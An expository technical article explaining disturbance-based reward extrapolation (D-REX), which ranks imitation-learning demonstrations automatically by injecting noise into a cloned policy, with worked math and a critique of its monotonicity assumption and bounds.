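# Automatic rankings from noise injection into behavioral cloning policies

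## Why rank demonstrations automatically, and what came before?

In imitation learning, a robot or game-playing program learns a task from recorded examples of someone attempting it. It seldom does better than the examples. One way past that limit is to rank examples of different quality from worst to best, so that the program can learn what separates good attempts from bad ones and go further in the same direction. Usually a person ranks them by watching videos. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proposed disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which ranks examples automatically. It adds random noise to an imitation of the demonstrator to generate worse examples, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour.

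### Imitation and its ceiling

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. At each time step the environment is in some *state* (the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, say, or the picture on a game screen) and the learner chooses an *action*, such as a set of motor torques or a joystick move. A *policy* is the rule for choosing: it gives a probability to each action in each state. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a *rollout* is a trajectory that comes from running a policy once. A *reward function* $R$ attaches a number to each state, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers along the way, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

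$$J(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t)$$

A policy's return is the average return of its rollouts. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return.

A *demonstration* is a trajectory produced by someone or something attempting the task. In imitation learning, the learner has demonstrations but no access to the task's real reward function. In benchmark experiments, the experimenters have this function but withhold it from the learner, using it only to compute the result's score, called the *true return*.

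The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioral cloning*. It treats every recorded pair of state and action as a training example and adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, to give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in each state. This is ordinary supervised learning with no reward, so a *cloned policy* copies the demonstrator's bad habits as closely as the good ones. It also tends to do somewhat worse than the demonstrator, because errors compound. A small mistake takes the policy into a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make a bigger mistake. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, describe an early self-driving car that steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

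*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that function by reinforcement learning. The inference is badly underdetermined, because a reward function that is constant everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and so explains any demonstration. IRL methods therefore add some further principle to choose among the candidates, but most still look for a reward under which the demonstrations rank at or near the top, so if the demonstrator is slow, the reward will favour slow behaviour.

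Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, called this limit a critical flaw, and their experiments show how severe it can be. They trained two standard imitation methods on deliberately mediocre demonstrations of eight Atari games. A form of cloning that works from video without recorded actions fell short of the average demonstration in all eight games, and generative adversarial imitation learning beat the average in one. Neither method had much record of success on Atari, so these results exaggerate the general case, but both also usually failed to beat the average demonstration on simulated walking robots, where they normally work.

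In principle, a learner can do better than its demonstrator. Someone who knows how a drawer should be opened may still be clumsy when steering a robot arm by joystick, and a learner that inferred the intention could carry it out better. Researchers call this *extrapolation*, which means achieving a higher true return than the average demonstration or, on a stricter definition, than the best one.

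### Learning a reward from ranked trajectories

To extrapolate, the learner needs to know which differences between trajectories matter, and a ranking carries that information. Take two trajectories, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, of which $\tau_j$ is the better. Let $\hat{R}_\theta$ be a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that outputs a reward for each state. Add up its rewards along each trajectory and call the two sums $S_i$ and $S_j$. They imply a probability that $\tau_j$ is the better one, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

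$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\ln \frac{e^{S_j}}{e^{S_i} + e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose the network's rewards sum to 3 along the better trajectory and to 1 along the worse. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, so the probability is $20.1/22.8 \approx 0.88$ and the loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$. If the sums were swapped, the probability would drop to 0.12 and the loss would rise to 2.13. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many pairs.

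The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same 0.88, so the learned reward has no meaningful zero point. A constant reward function, a common problem in IRL, is also no longer a good solution. On two trajectories of equal length, it gives a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while any reward that orders them correctly has a lower loss.

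The formula is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, from 1952. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought it to deep reinforcement learning, comparing it to chess Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) still train their robot reward models with this loss, extended so that one model can score speed, safety and other qualities separately.

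Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), by Brown, Goo and colleagues, needs only a ranked set of demonstrations at the start. A dozen demonstrations yield just 66 pairs, very few for training a neural network, so T-REX trains on *snippets*, short consecutive pieces of the trajectories. Each snippet takes the rank of its trajectory. For most of the Atari games, the team cut 6,000 pairs of snippets from 12 demonstrations, with each snippet 50 to 100 observations long. These labels are less reliable, since a bad game can contain a good minute. The team also started the better game's snippet no earlier than the worse game's, so the network didn't have to rate the opening of a good game above the late stages of a poor one. They found this worked better than pairing at random.

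When the demonstrations were ranked by their true returns, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. The exception was Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0.

### What a human ranking costs

Those rankings came from the game's own score, which a real user would not have. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, put the Atari part of that work at more than 5,500 labels per policy. Even at five hours or less per task, the time adds up over many tasks and repeated experiments. Zhu and colleagues note that, because of the cost, most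 research on human preferences in robotics still replaces the human with a program that uses the true reward.

People also get rankings wrong. The T-REX team had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. They collected six labels per pair, kept the most common answer, and discarded ties and "not sure" pairs. The remaining labels agreed with the true returns between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game, though T-REX can tolerate a fair amount of such error. Christiano and colleagues accounted for human error in their model by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Some comparisons are also hard to judge. Torne and colleagues point out that if one trajectory is faster and the other safer, it is unclear which a person should prefer overall, and that short clips may come from different stages of the task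 and hardly be comparable.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues add two situations in which a ranking may not be available. In the first, the demonstrations were prerecorded and nobody ranked them at the time. Someone could still rank them later, so the obstacle is again the effort required. The second is harder to get around. If all the demonstrations are about equally good or, in the extreme case, there is only one, even a patient annotator has nothing to rank.

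T-REX had already tested one way to rank demonstrations without an annotator. The experimenters took trajectories from a program that was still learning a task and ranked them in the order it produced them, treating later ones as better. On simulated walking robots, the resulting policies mostly did about as well as those trained on true rankings. But this method requires recordings of a learner while it is improving, and a typical set of demonstrations comes from someone whose skill is not changing much.

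### Noisy trajectories before 2019

Bad trajectories are much easier to get than good ones, and IRL researchers had been generating them for years for a different purpose. In *maximum entropy* IRL, the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return. Calculating that probability requires dividing by the *partition function*, a sum over every trajectory that could have occurred. Nobody can compute this sum for a realistic robot, so researchers estimate it from a sample of trajectories that they generate.

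Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sampled trajectories from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Their reward was a weighted sum of features specified in advance, such as "the car is off the track". Roughly, the algorithm gives more influence to samples that already score well, then raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the samples do. On a 50-by-50 grid, ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories were enough to recover a reward close to the true one. They also tested the method on the children's game ball-in-a-cup, with ten motion-captured human demonstrations. Once the method had 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a policy that caught the ball every time, but describing the task took 290 features.

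Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) presented path integral IRL in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*. The method samples trajectories near the demonstration by perturbing it, and assumes only that the demonstration is better than those samples. They applied it to robotic grasping and manipulation, again with a weighted sum of features.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues describe both methods as special cases of their own, with a single level of noise and a linear reward. The methods are more alike than this suggests. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) write the probability of the demonstration as its exponential term divided by the sum of that term and the terms for all the sampled trajectories. With one sampled trajectory, and with cost read as negative reward, this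 is exactly the pairwise ranking formula. With twenty, the demonstration has to score higher than all of them, but the formula does not rank the twenty against each other.

Where the bad trajectories come from also matters. Mehrdad and colleagues warn that sampling only near the demonstration may miss the varied failures that would represent the task as a whole. When they re-ran path integral IRL from 20 noisy rollouts on a simple navigation problem, it failed to learn to avoid obstacles, but they attribute this to two conflicting features, so it is weak evidence about the sampling. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaces the fixed source of samples with the policy being trained, which improves as the cost function does. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine,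 2017), develops this approach. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, derives a reward from the classifier's output, trains the policy on that reward, and repeats. The policy does best when the classifier can no longer tell the two apart, so the target is again the demonstrator's level of performance.

### Noise for robustness

Robot learning has another tradition of adding noise, which is easy to confuse with D-REX because the mechanics look similar. The best-known example is DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), in which Laskey and colleagues disturb the demonstrator's controls *during* the demonstration. The demonstrator has to correct for the disturbance, so a policy cloned from the recording learns from examples of getting back on course. DART sets the noise to resemble the errors the clone is likely to make, by alternating between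 collecting demonstrations, training a clone and re-estimating the noise from the clone's mistakes. When four people taught a Toyota robot to pick objects out of clutter, DART improved on plain cloning by 62% on average. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, that mixing clean demonstrations with noisily executed ones prevents cloning errors from growing exponentially over time. The proof applies to smooth systems in which the expert recovers from small disturbances, and it requires the recorded actions to be the ones the expert intended.

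DART adds noise to widen the range of states in the training data and does not rank trajectories. It treats every recorded action as correct, and the less the noise harms performance, the better. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%. Noise that mild would be nearly useless for ranking, because the trajectories have to differ in quality for their order to mean anything.

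D-REX therefore degrades a clone of the demonstrator, rather than the demonstrator itself, by adding known amounts of noise, up to the point of purely random behaviour. The amount of noise then serves as the ranking label.

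## How does added noise turn unranked demonstrations into ranked ones?

D-REX trains a clone of the demonstrator on unranked demonstrations and runs the clone at several noise levels. It labels the less noisy run in each pair as the better one, fits a reward network to those labels, and trains a new policy on the network's reward. Only the noise and the labels were new in 2019. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes D-REX as T-REX with a different source of rankings, because both fit the reward with the same pairwise loss.

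### From one clone to thousands of ranked pairs

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on seven Atari games and on two robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. They took the demonstrations from programs they had trained on the true reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They stopped this training early, when the programs did much better than acting randomly but were still far from their eventual best. Each robot's clone learned from one demonstration of 1,000 state-action pairs, and each game's clone learned from 10 demonstrations.

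The recordings have to include the demonstrator's actions, since the clone learns to predict them. T-REX needs only the states, so a video is enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences* (2021), a walkthrough of both methods, describes this as a large advantage of T-REX.

The trained clone then runs in the environment with noise. A robot's action is a list of $n$ motor commands, each between −1 and 1. At noise level ε, the program chooses the action at each step as follows:

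$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s_t) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \\ \text{a uniform random draw from } [-1,1]^n & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s_t)$ is the clone's action in state $s_t$. A random draw replaces all $n$ commands at once. At ε = 0.05, a 1,000-step rollout contains about 50 random actions scattered throughout.

In a game, the action is one of $|A|$ possible moves, and the probability of each is:

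$$\pi(a \mid s, \varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{if } a = \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s) \\[2mm] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The clone's move gets the extra $\varepsilon/|A|$ because a random draw sometimes lands on it. With four possible moves and ε = 0.5, the clone's move has a probability of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125. At ε = 1 all four have a probability of 0.25, so the clone no longer affects which move is chosen.

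Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, write both cases as one mixture that gives weight ε to a uniformly random policy and weight 1 − ε to the clone. For a real table-tennis robot controlled through joint speeds, they instead added Gaussian noise to the speed commands so that the arm would still move smoothly.

D-REX records $K$ rollouts at each noise level. It then takes every pair of rollouts from different levels and labels the one with less noise as better. Rollouts from the same level count as equally good and form no pair. These are the settings that Brown and colleagues used:

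| | MuJoCo robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per task | 1 | 10 |
| Noise levels | 20 (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95) | 5 (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) |
| Rollouts per level ($K$) | 5 | 20 |
| Cross-level pairs of rollouts | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Pairs at least 0.3 apart in noise | 2,625 | rule not used |
| Pairs of snippets for training | 3 sets of 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Snippet length | up to 50 steps | 50 to 200 frames |
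| PPO training on the learned reward | 1 million steps | 50 million frames |

With $d$ noise levels and $K$ rollouts per level, there are $K^2 \cdot d(d-1)/2$ pairs of rollouts from different levels. On Atari, five levels form 10 pairs of levels, each with 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of rollouts. On MuJoCo, 20 levels form 190 pairs of levels, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of rollouts. The team discarded MuJoCo pairs whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart, which left 105 pairs of levels and 2,625 pairs of rollouts.

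The 4,000 Atari labels far outnumber the 66 pairs that T-REX got from a dozen ranked demonstrations, but they all follow from a single ordering of five noise levels, so they are not separate judgements. If a clone plays as well at ε = 0.25 as at ε = 0.02, all 400 labels for that pair of levels are worthless, and recording more rollouts will not help.

The reward network trains on these labels, and PPO then trains a new policy using the network's output as its reward. Generating the noisy rollouts takes fewer steps than PPO. On a robot, 100 rollouts of 1,000 steps come to a tenth of PPO's training steps. The rollouts require a simulator, or a machine that can safely act at random, whereas T-REX can fit its reward without running anything in the environment. The team ran PPO three times per task with different random seeds and reported the run with the highest true return, which a user without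 the true reward could not identify.

According to the *D-REX Project Page*, users can swap out the imitation method, the kind of noise, the reward-learning algorithm and the policy optimizer. OpenDILab's *DREX in MetaDrive*, an open-source version for a driving simulator, uses 11 noise levels from 0 to 1 and 20 rollouts per level. It keeps one rollout per level for validation, and the other 19 from each level form 19,855 cross-level pairs. By default, though, the program trains on only 6,000 partial trajectories. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* (2025) uses D-REX as its main inspiration and benchmark.

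### What the reward network learns from noise

A noise label is useful because noise changes how often features occur, even though the label itself contains no information about walking or driving. Brown and colleagues reason that a feature is probably bad if it becomes more common as noise rises, probably good if it becomes rarer, and probably unimportant if it is equally common at every noise level.

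Suppose that three features of a racing game occur this often, on average, in a snippet of the clone's driving:

| Count per snippet | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars overtaken | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Barrier hits | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Frames with snow | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Let the reward be a weighted sum of the three counts, with all weights at zero to begin with. Every snippet then has a total reward of 0, and every pair has a loss of 0.69. For one pair, a training step changes the weights by

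$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(1-P)\,(\phi_{\text{better}} - \phi_{\text{worse}})$$

where $\phi$ stands for a snippet's three counts, $P$ for the predicted probability that the better snippet is better, and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. A weight therefore rises if its feature is more common in the better snippet, and it rises faster when the prediction is poor.

Over the three pairs of noise levels, the average differences are +3.33 cars overtaken, −4 barrier hits and 0 frames with snow. With $P = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, one step gives weights of 0.17, −0.20 and 0. The total reward is now 0.8 for the clone without noise, −0.3 at ε = 0.5 and −1.2 for random driving, and the average loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.25. Further training enlarges the weights for overtaking and barrier hits. The weight for snow stays at zero, because the difference in its count is always zero. (In real data the counts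 vary from snippet to snippet, so an irrelevant feature gets small pushes in both directions that roughly cancel.)

The same weights apply to driving that no rollout contains. A snippet with 10 cars overtaken and no barrier hits would have a total reward of 1.7, about twice the clone's 0.8. D-REX can extrapolate because the network learns from the noisy rollouts what makes driving worse than the clone's, and PPO then searches for driving with a higher reward than the clone's.

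But the weights measure how noise changes the clone's behavior, which is only indirect evidence of what the task rewards. If the game gave one point per overtaken car and nothing for avoiding the barrier, the learned reward would still put more weight on barrier hits, because noise changes them more. Random steering also makes the car jitter, so the network may learn to reward smooth driving even if the game doesn't. And if the game gave a large bonus for finishing a lap, but the clone never finished one at any noise level, the bonus's weight would stay at zero, as the snow's does.

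A real reward network has to learn its own features from joint angles or pixels. The loss also doesn't limit how large the network's weights can grow, because once the network orders every pair correctly, doubling all the rewards lowers the loss further. For the robots, Brown and colleagues added a penalty on large weights. For the games, they held back a fifth of the pairs and stopped training when the error on those pairs had not improved for six checks in a row.

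### Snippets, noise gaps and averaged networks

A hundred rollouts are still few examples for a network that takes pixels as input, so D-REX trains on snippets, as T-REX does. For each of the 40,000 Atari pairs, the program picks two noise levels, then one rollout from each level, and cuts a random snippet from each rollout. It keeps only every fourth observation, because each observation already contains four consecutive frames.

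Cutting rollouts into snippets makes the labels less reliable, because the number of random actions in a short snippet depends partly on chance. The problem is smaller than in T-REX because the noise level is constant throughout a rollout. For example, 50-step snippets made at ε = 0.50 and ε = 0.55 contain 25 and 27.5 random actions on average, but in about 27% of such pairs the snippet labelled as better contains more random actions than the other. At ε = 0.35 and ε = 0.65, this happens in fewer than one pair in 1,000.

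That is a good reason to discard pairs whose noise levels are less than 0.3 apart, which Brown and colleagues found made reward learning on the robots more stable. The rule works less well for very short snippets, and the team set no minimum snippet length for the robots. With 10-step snippets at ε = 0.35 and ε = 0.65, the snippet with the lower noise level contains more random actions in about 5% of pairs. On Atari, the rule is less necessary because neighbouring noise levels are already at least 0.23 apart and the snippets are longer.

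The robot experiments also used three reward networks instead of one. Each trained on its own 5,000 pairs, and the team put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. T-REX had averaged five networks to prevent overfitting. A single network can fit chance patterns in its training sample and give some states far too high a reward. PPO, which searches for high reward, is likely to find those states. Networks trained on different samples are less likely to make the same mistake.

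None of these measures requires knowledge of the task, except perhaps in choosing the numbers.

### Task knowledge in the Atari version

Brown and colleagues present D-REX as the first imitation method to improve significantly on its demonstrations without extra supervision or side information, such as rewards or human preferences. This is accurate as far as labels go, since D-REX needs no human judgement about any individual trajectory and the learner never receives the true reward. But the Atari version does build in several judgements about the games.

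T-REX requires the better snippet in a pair to start no earlier than the worse one. Without this rule, the network could learn from the opening of good Breakout games that an intact wall of bricks is a good sign. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues suggest that the rule also encourages a reward that rises as the player makes progress. *SPLASH! Sample-efficient Preference-based inverse reinforcement learning for Long-horizon Adversarial tasks* partly attributes T-REX's failure in long games such as Hero to the difficulty of comparing different sections of a long task.

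The rule assumes that later parts of a game are better. Suppose two games are equally long and the program first picks a random starting point in the worse one, as in T-REX. On average, the worse snippet then starts halfway through the available time and the better one starts three quarters of the way through. Anything on the screen that changes steadily over time therefore helps predict the label, whatever the noise did. This does little harm if the player makes steady progress, but it can mislead the network in games that can be lost.

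The team also masked the on-screen score and number of lives in every game. In Enduro, a racing game, they masked the half of the dashboard that shows the car's position in the race, and in Seaquest, a submarine game, they masked the oxygen meter and the number of rescued divers. The T-REX paper explains that the network might otherwise look only at the score, for instance by recognising how many digits it has. Masking makes the experiment a stricter test because it takes information away from the learner, but someone had to know which parts of the screen indicate success.

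The lowest noise level on Atari is 0.02 because a clone with no randomness often gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to release a new ball after losing one. A clone that never presses it will wait indefinitely, and this idle rollout would be ranked best. In a game with four possible moves, a noise level of 0.02 produces any given move by chance about once in 200 decisions, which is enough to restart play.

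A less obvious assumption comes from a step meant only to fix the scale of the rewards. On Atari, the team passed the network's output through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, before giving it to PPO. The pairwise loss sets no zero point for the reward, so it doesn't determine whether ordinary play should earn a positive or a negative reward. The sign strongly affects what PPO learns, because positive rewards favor longer games and negative ones favor losing quickly. The sigmoid makes every reward positive, which adds a bonus for staying alive.

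To test whether this bonus alone could explain D-REX's results, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on a reward of +1 for every time step. That agent beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games: Breakout (69 against 59), Beam Rider (5,584 against 2,216) and Q*bert (17,074 against 850). It scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX outscored this agent in every game except Pong, so its rewards contain more than a survival bonus. But in games where survival alone is enough to beat the demonstrator, a score above the demonstrations is weak evidence that the network learned anything from the noise labels.

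The bonus also sometimes led the agent to stay at the start screen and collect a nearly endless stream of small rewards. To prevent this, the team added four 500-step recordings in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below all the rollouts, even the purely random ones. Training then lowers the network's output for an idle screen relative to everything else. The sigmoid turns an output of −5, for example, into a reward of only 0.007. The team acknowledges that these "no-op" recordings put some domain knowledge into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in extremely risky situations.

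The robot experiments used none of these Atari measures, but a simulator can also supply knowledge of the task. In the usual versions of Hopper and of Ant, a four-legged robot, an episode ends when the robot enters an "unhealthy" state, such as after a fall. Chen and colleagues point out that the true return is then almost proportional to the length of the episode, so any constant positive reward correlates with it almost perfectly. A Hopper that earns +1 per step will learn to hop forward, because it has to keep moving to stay up and cannot hop backward. They turned off this early ending for both robots before comparing D-REX with their own method.

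## Why should more noise make a cloned policy worse?

Every D-REX label depends on the *monotonicity assumption*: each time the noise level rises, the clone's true return falls. Brown and colleagues call this a weak assumption, and it sounds like one. The clone of a half-competent demonstrator plays better than chance, at ε = 1 it plays exactly at chance, and more random actions ought to move it steadily from one to the other. An appendix to their paper tries to prove this by counting wrong actions. The count is sound on its own assumptions, but the step from wrong actions to returns doesn't hold in general. (The paper's main theorem, that a learner beats its demonstrator if the demonstrator is far enough from optimal and the learned reward and final policy are accurate enough, doesn't involve noise at all.)

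### Counting wrong actions

Suppose a game has $|A|$ possible moves, exactly one of which is best in each state, and the clone picks the best one with probability β. With probability 1 − ε the clone chooses the move, and it is wrong with probability 1 − β. With probability ε the move is random, and it is wrong with probability $(|A|-1)/|A|$. The overall chance of a wrong move is therefore

$$p(\varepsilon) = (1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

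This is a straight line in ε, with slope

$$\frac{dp}{d\varepsilon} = -(1-\beta) + 1 - \frac{1}{|A|} = \beta - \frac{1}{|A|}$$

A random pick is right with probability $1/|A|$, so wrong moves become more common with noise only if the clone beats a random pick.

Brown and colleagues go on to assume that $|A|$ is large, which turns the formula into $1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)$. The slope is then β, which is positive for any clone that is ever right, so the condition disappears from the algebra. (Their main text does ask for a clone that is significantly better than random.) With four moves, the difference is easy to see:

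| Chance of a wrong move, 4 possible moves | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7, exact | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.7, simplified | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1 |
| β = 0.2, exact | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.2, simplified | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |

The simplified formula predicts that the weak clone's errors rise with noise, when they actually fall. Still, the exact condition is easy to meet. A clone of a passable player should be right more than one time in four, and with 18 moves, the most an Atari joystick allows, the required accuracy drops to about 0.06.

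The argument doesn't carry over to the robots, because it assumes a finite set of actions. Hopper's motor commands vary continuously, so a clone has essentially no chance of choosing exactly the best one. β is then 0, every action is wrong at every noise level, and the count is the same for a good clone as for one that acts at random.

For games, the appendix also covers how much the number of wrong moves varies between rollouts. If each of $T$ moves is wrong independently with probability $p$, the number of wrong moves has a binomial distribution with mean $Tp$, and in a long rollout it stays close to that mean. With β = 0.7, four possible moves and 1,000 steps, the clone makes about 412 wrong moves at ε = 0.25 and 525 at ε = 0.5. The standard deviation is about 16 at both levels, so a rollout at the lower level would almost never contain more wrong moves than one at the higher level.

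### What the count hides

The derivation assumes one best action per state, a β that is the same in every state, and visited states that are independent of each other. Extending it from wrong actions to returns also requires assuming that every wrong action lowers the return by the same amount. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a constant β and independent states are simplifications.

In many states several actions are equally good. For example, it may hardly matter where the paddle goes in Breakout while the ball is still far away. If $k$ actions are best in every state, a random pick is right with probability $k/|A|$ and the slope becomes $\beta - k/|A|$. With two best actions out of four, the error rate of a clone that is right 40% of the time falls from 0.60 without noise to 0.50 when every action is random. Noise therefore makes a clone worse only if the clone plays better than random,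 and random play can do well in a game where many actions are good.

A constant β does not account for a clone being most reliable where it has examples. Suppose β is 0.7 in states like those in the demonstrations and 0.2 elsewhere, and that at ε = 0.5 the noise keeps the clone in unfamiliar states half the time. Its average β is then 0.45, and with four moves it is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 52.5% if β were 0.7 everywhere. Most of the increase in errors then comes in the first half of the noise range. In the unfamiliar states, noise reduces errors because a random pick is right 25% of the time and the clone only 20%.

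Some errors also lower the score far more than others. The Breakout clone that never releases a new ball could be right in 99% of states and still score next to nothing. Noise makes it wrong more often but raises its score, because random actions sometimes release the ball.

The assumption that states are independent probably leaves out the most. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. In the first round, the correct button is the digit shown in a picture. In each later round, it is the digit shown if the previous correct answer was 0, and the other digit if it was 1 (the exclusive-or, or XOR, of the two). A player who relies on its own previous answer will, after one mistake, be wrong in every round until a second mistake corrects it.

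Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula that fits this game. If the player slips with probability $q$ per round, the expected number of wrong answers in $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2q)^{T+1}}{4q} + \frac{1}{2}$$

Over 100 rounds, a slip rate of 1% leads to about 29 wrong answers, where the independent count would give 1. A slip rate of 10% leads to 48, and pressing buttons at random leads to 50, so almost all the damage is done by the time the slip rate reaches 10%.

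In the same game, noise can also reduce errors. A clone that gets the opening round wrong and then applies the XOR rule perfectly would agree with the expert 99 times when tested on the expert's own record of 100 rounds, but it gets all 100 wrong when it plays for itself. At ε = 0.1, a random press soon ends the run of wrong answers, and the total falls to about 55. Under the independent count with β = 0.99, wrong answers would instead rise from 1 to 6.

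### A bound that points the wrong way

To deal with errors that compound in this way, Brown and colleagues add a corollary:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot\mid\varepsilon)) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\,\bigl(1-\beta(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $T$ is the number of steps. They present this as proof that the gap between the noisy clone and the expert grows as ε goes from 0 to 1. Their proof substitutes the simplified error rate into a theorem from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), which shows that an imitator's worst-case shortfall grows with the square of the task's length.

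In that theorem, $J$ is a cost, so lower is better. In Ross and colleagues' restatement, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the total. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability $p$ on the expert's states, its total cost is at most $J(\pi^*) + T^2p$. The D-REX paper defines $J$ as return, so higher is better. With that definition, the corollary bounds the noisy clone's return above by the expert's return plus a positive number. If the expert is optimal, every policy satisfies this bound at every noise level, so the bound doesn't show whether noise does harm.

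Reading $J$ as a cost makes the inequality meaningful, but it still doesn't show that noise makes the clone worse. The inequality sets an upper limit on the noisy clone's cost, and this limit rises with noise even if the actual cost does not. For example, if every step has a cost of 0.5 whatever the player does, the total is $T/2$ at every noise level, while the limit rises exactly as before. Proving that noise hurts would require a *lower* limit on the cost at the higher noise level that exceeds the upper limit at the lower one.

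The limit is also far too loose to be informative. Over 1,000 steps the total cost can't exceed 1,000, but with β = 0.7 the corollary allows an extra 300,000 at ε = 0 and an extra 1,000,000 at ε = 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the bound on the extra cost as roughly the smaller of $T$ and $T^2p$. Once $p$ exceeds $1/T$, which is one wrong action in a thousand for a 1,000-step task, $T$ is the smaller of the two, and the theorem adds nothing to the fact that costs are bounded. Even a perfect clone exceeds that rate at ε = 0.05, the lowest non-zero noise level in the robot experiments.

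Ross and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that at least one task comes close to it, not that every task does. Rajaraman and colleagues explain the quadratic growth with a task in which the player can never recover from a mistake and incurs the full cost at every step from then on. With one error per 10,000 actions, about a tenth of 1,000-step runs contain a mistake, on average halfway through, so the expected cost is 48. More noise raises the cost in this task, but only slightly once the error rate is high. The expected cost is 981 out of 1,000 at an error rate of 5% and 998 at 30%. A ranking of the higher noise levels would be correct, but it would be based on very small differences.

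In tasks at the other extreme, the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. For these, Ross and colleagues prove a much smaller bound, $uTp$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and $p$ is the error rate on the states that the imitator itself visits. This bound describes such tasks better, but it is still only an upper limit.

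### The exact condition for a decline

It is possible to skip the error count and ask directly how the return changes with ε. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any smoothly adjustable policy, gives the slope of a policy's return with respect to any of its parameters. Here the parameter is ε. As it rises, probability moves at a constant rate from the clone's action to a uniformly random one, so the slope is

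$$\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_s d_\varepsilon(s)\left[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q_\varepsilon(s,a) - Q_\varepsilon\bigl(s,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s)\bigr)\right]$$

where $J$ is now the true return, $d_\varepsilon(s)$ is how often the noisy policy visits state $s$ (with later visits discounted), and $Q_\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the average return from taking action $a$ in that state and then carrying on with the same noisy policy.

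Slightly increasing the noise from level ε lowers the return if the clone's action leads to a higher return than a random action, on average over the states that the noisy policy visits. This comparison assumes that later actions will be noisy too.
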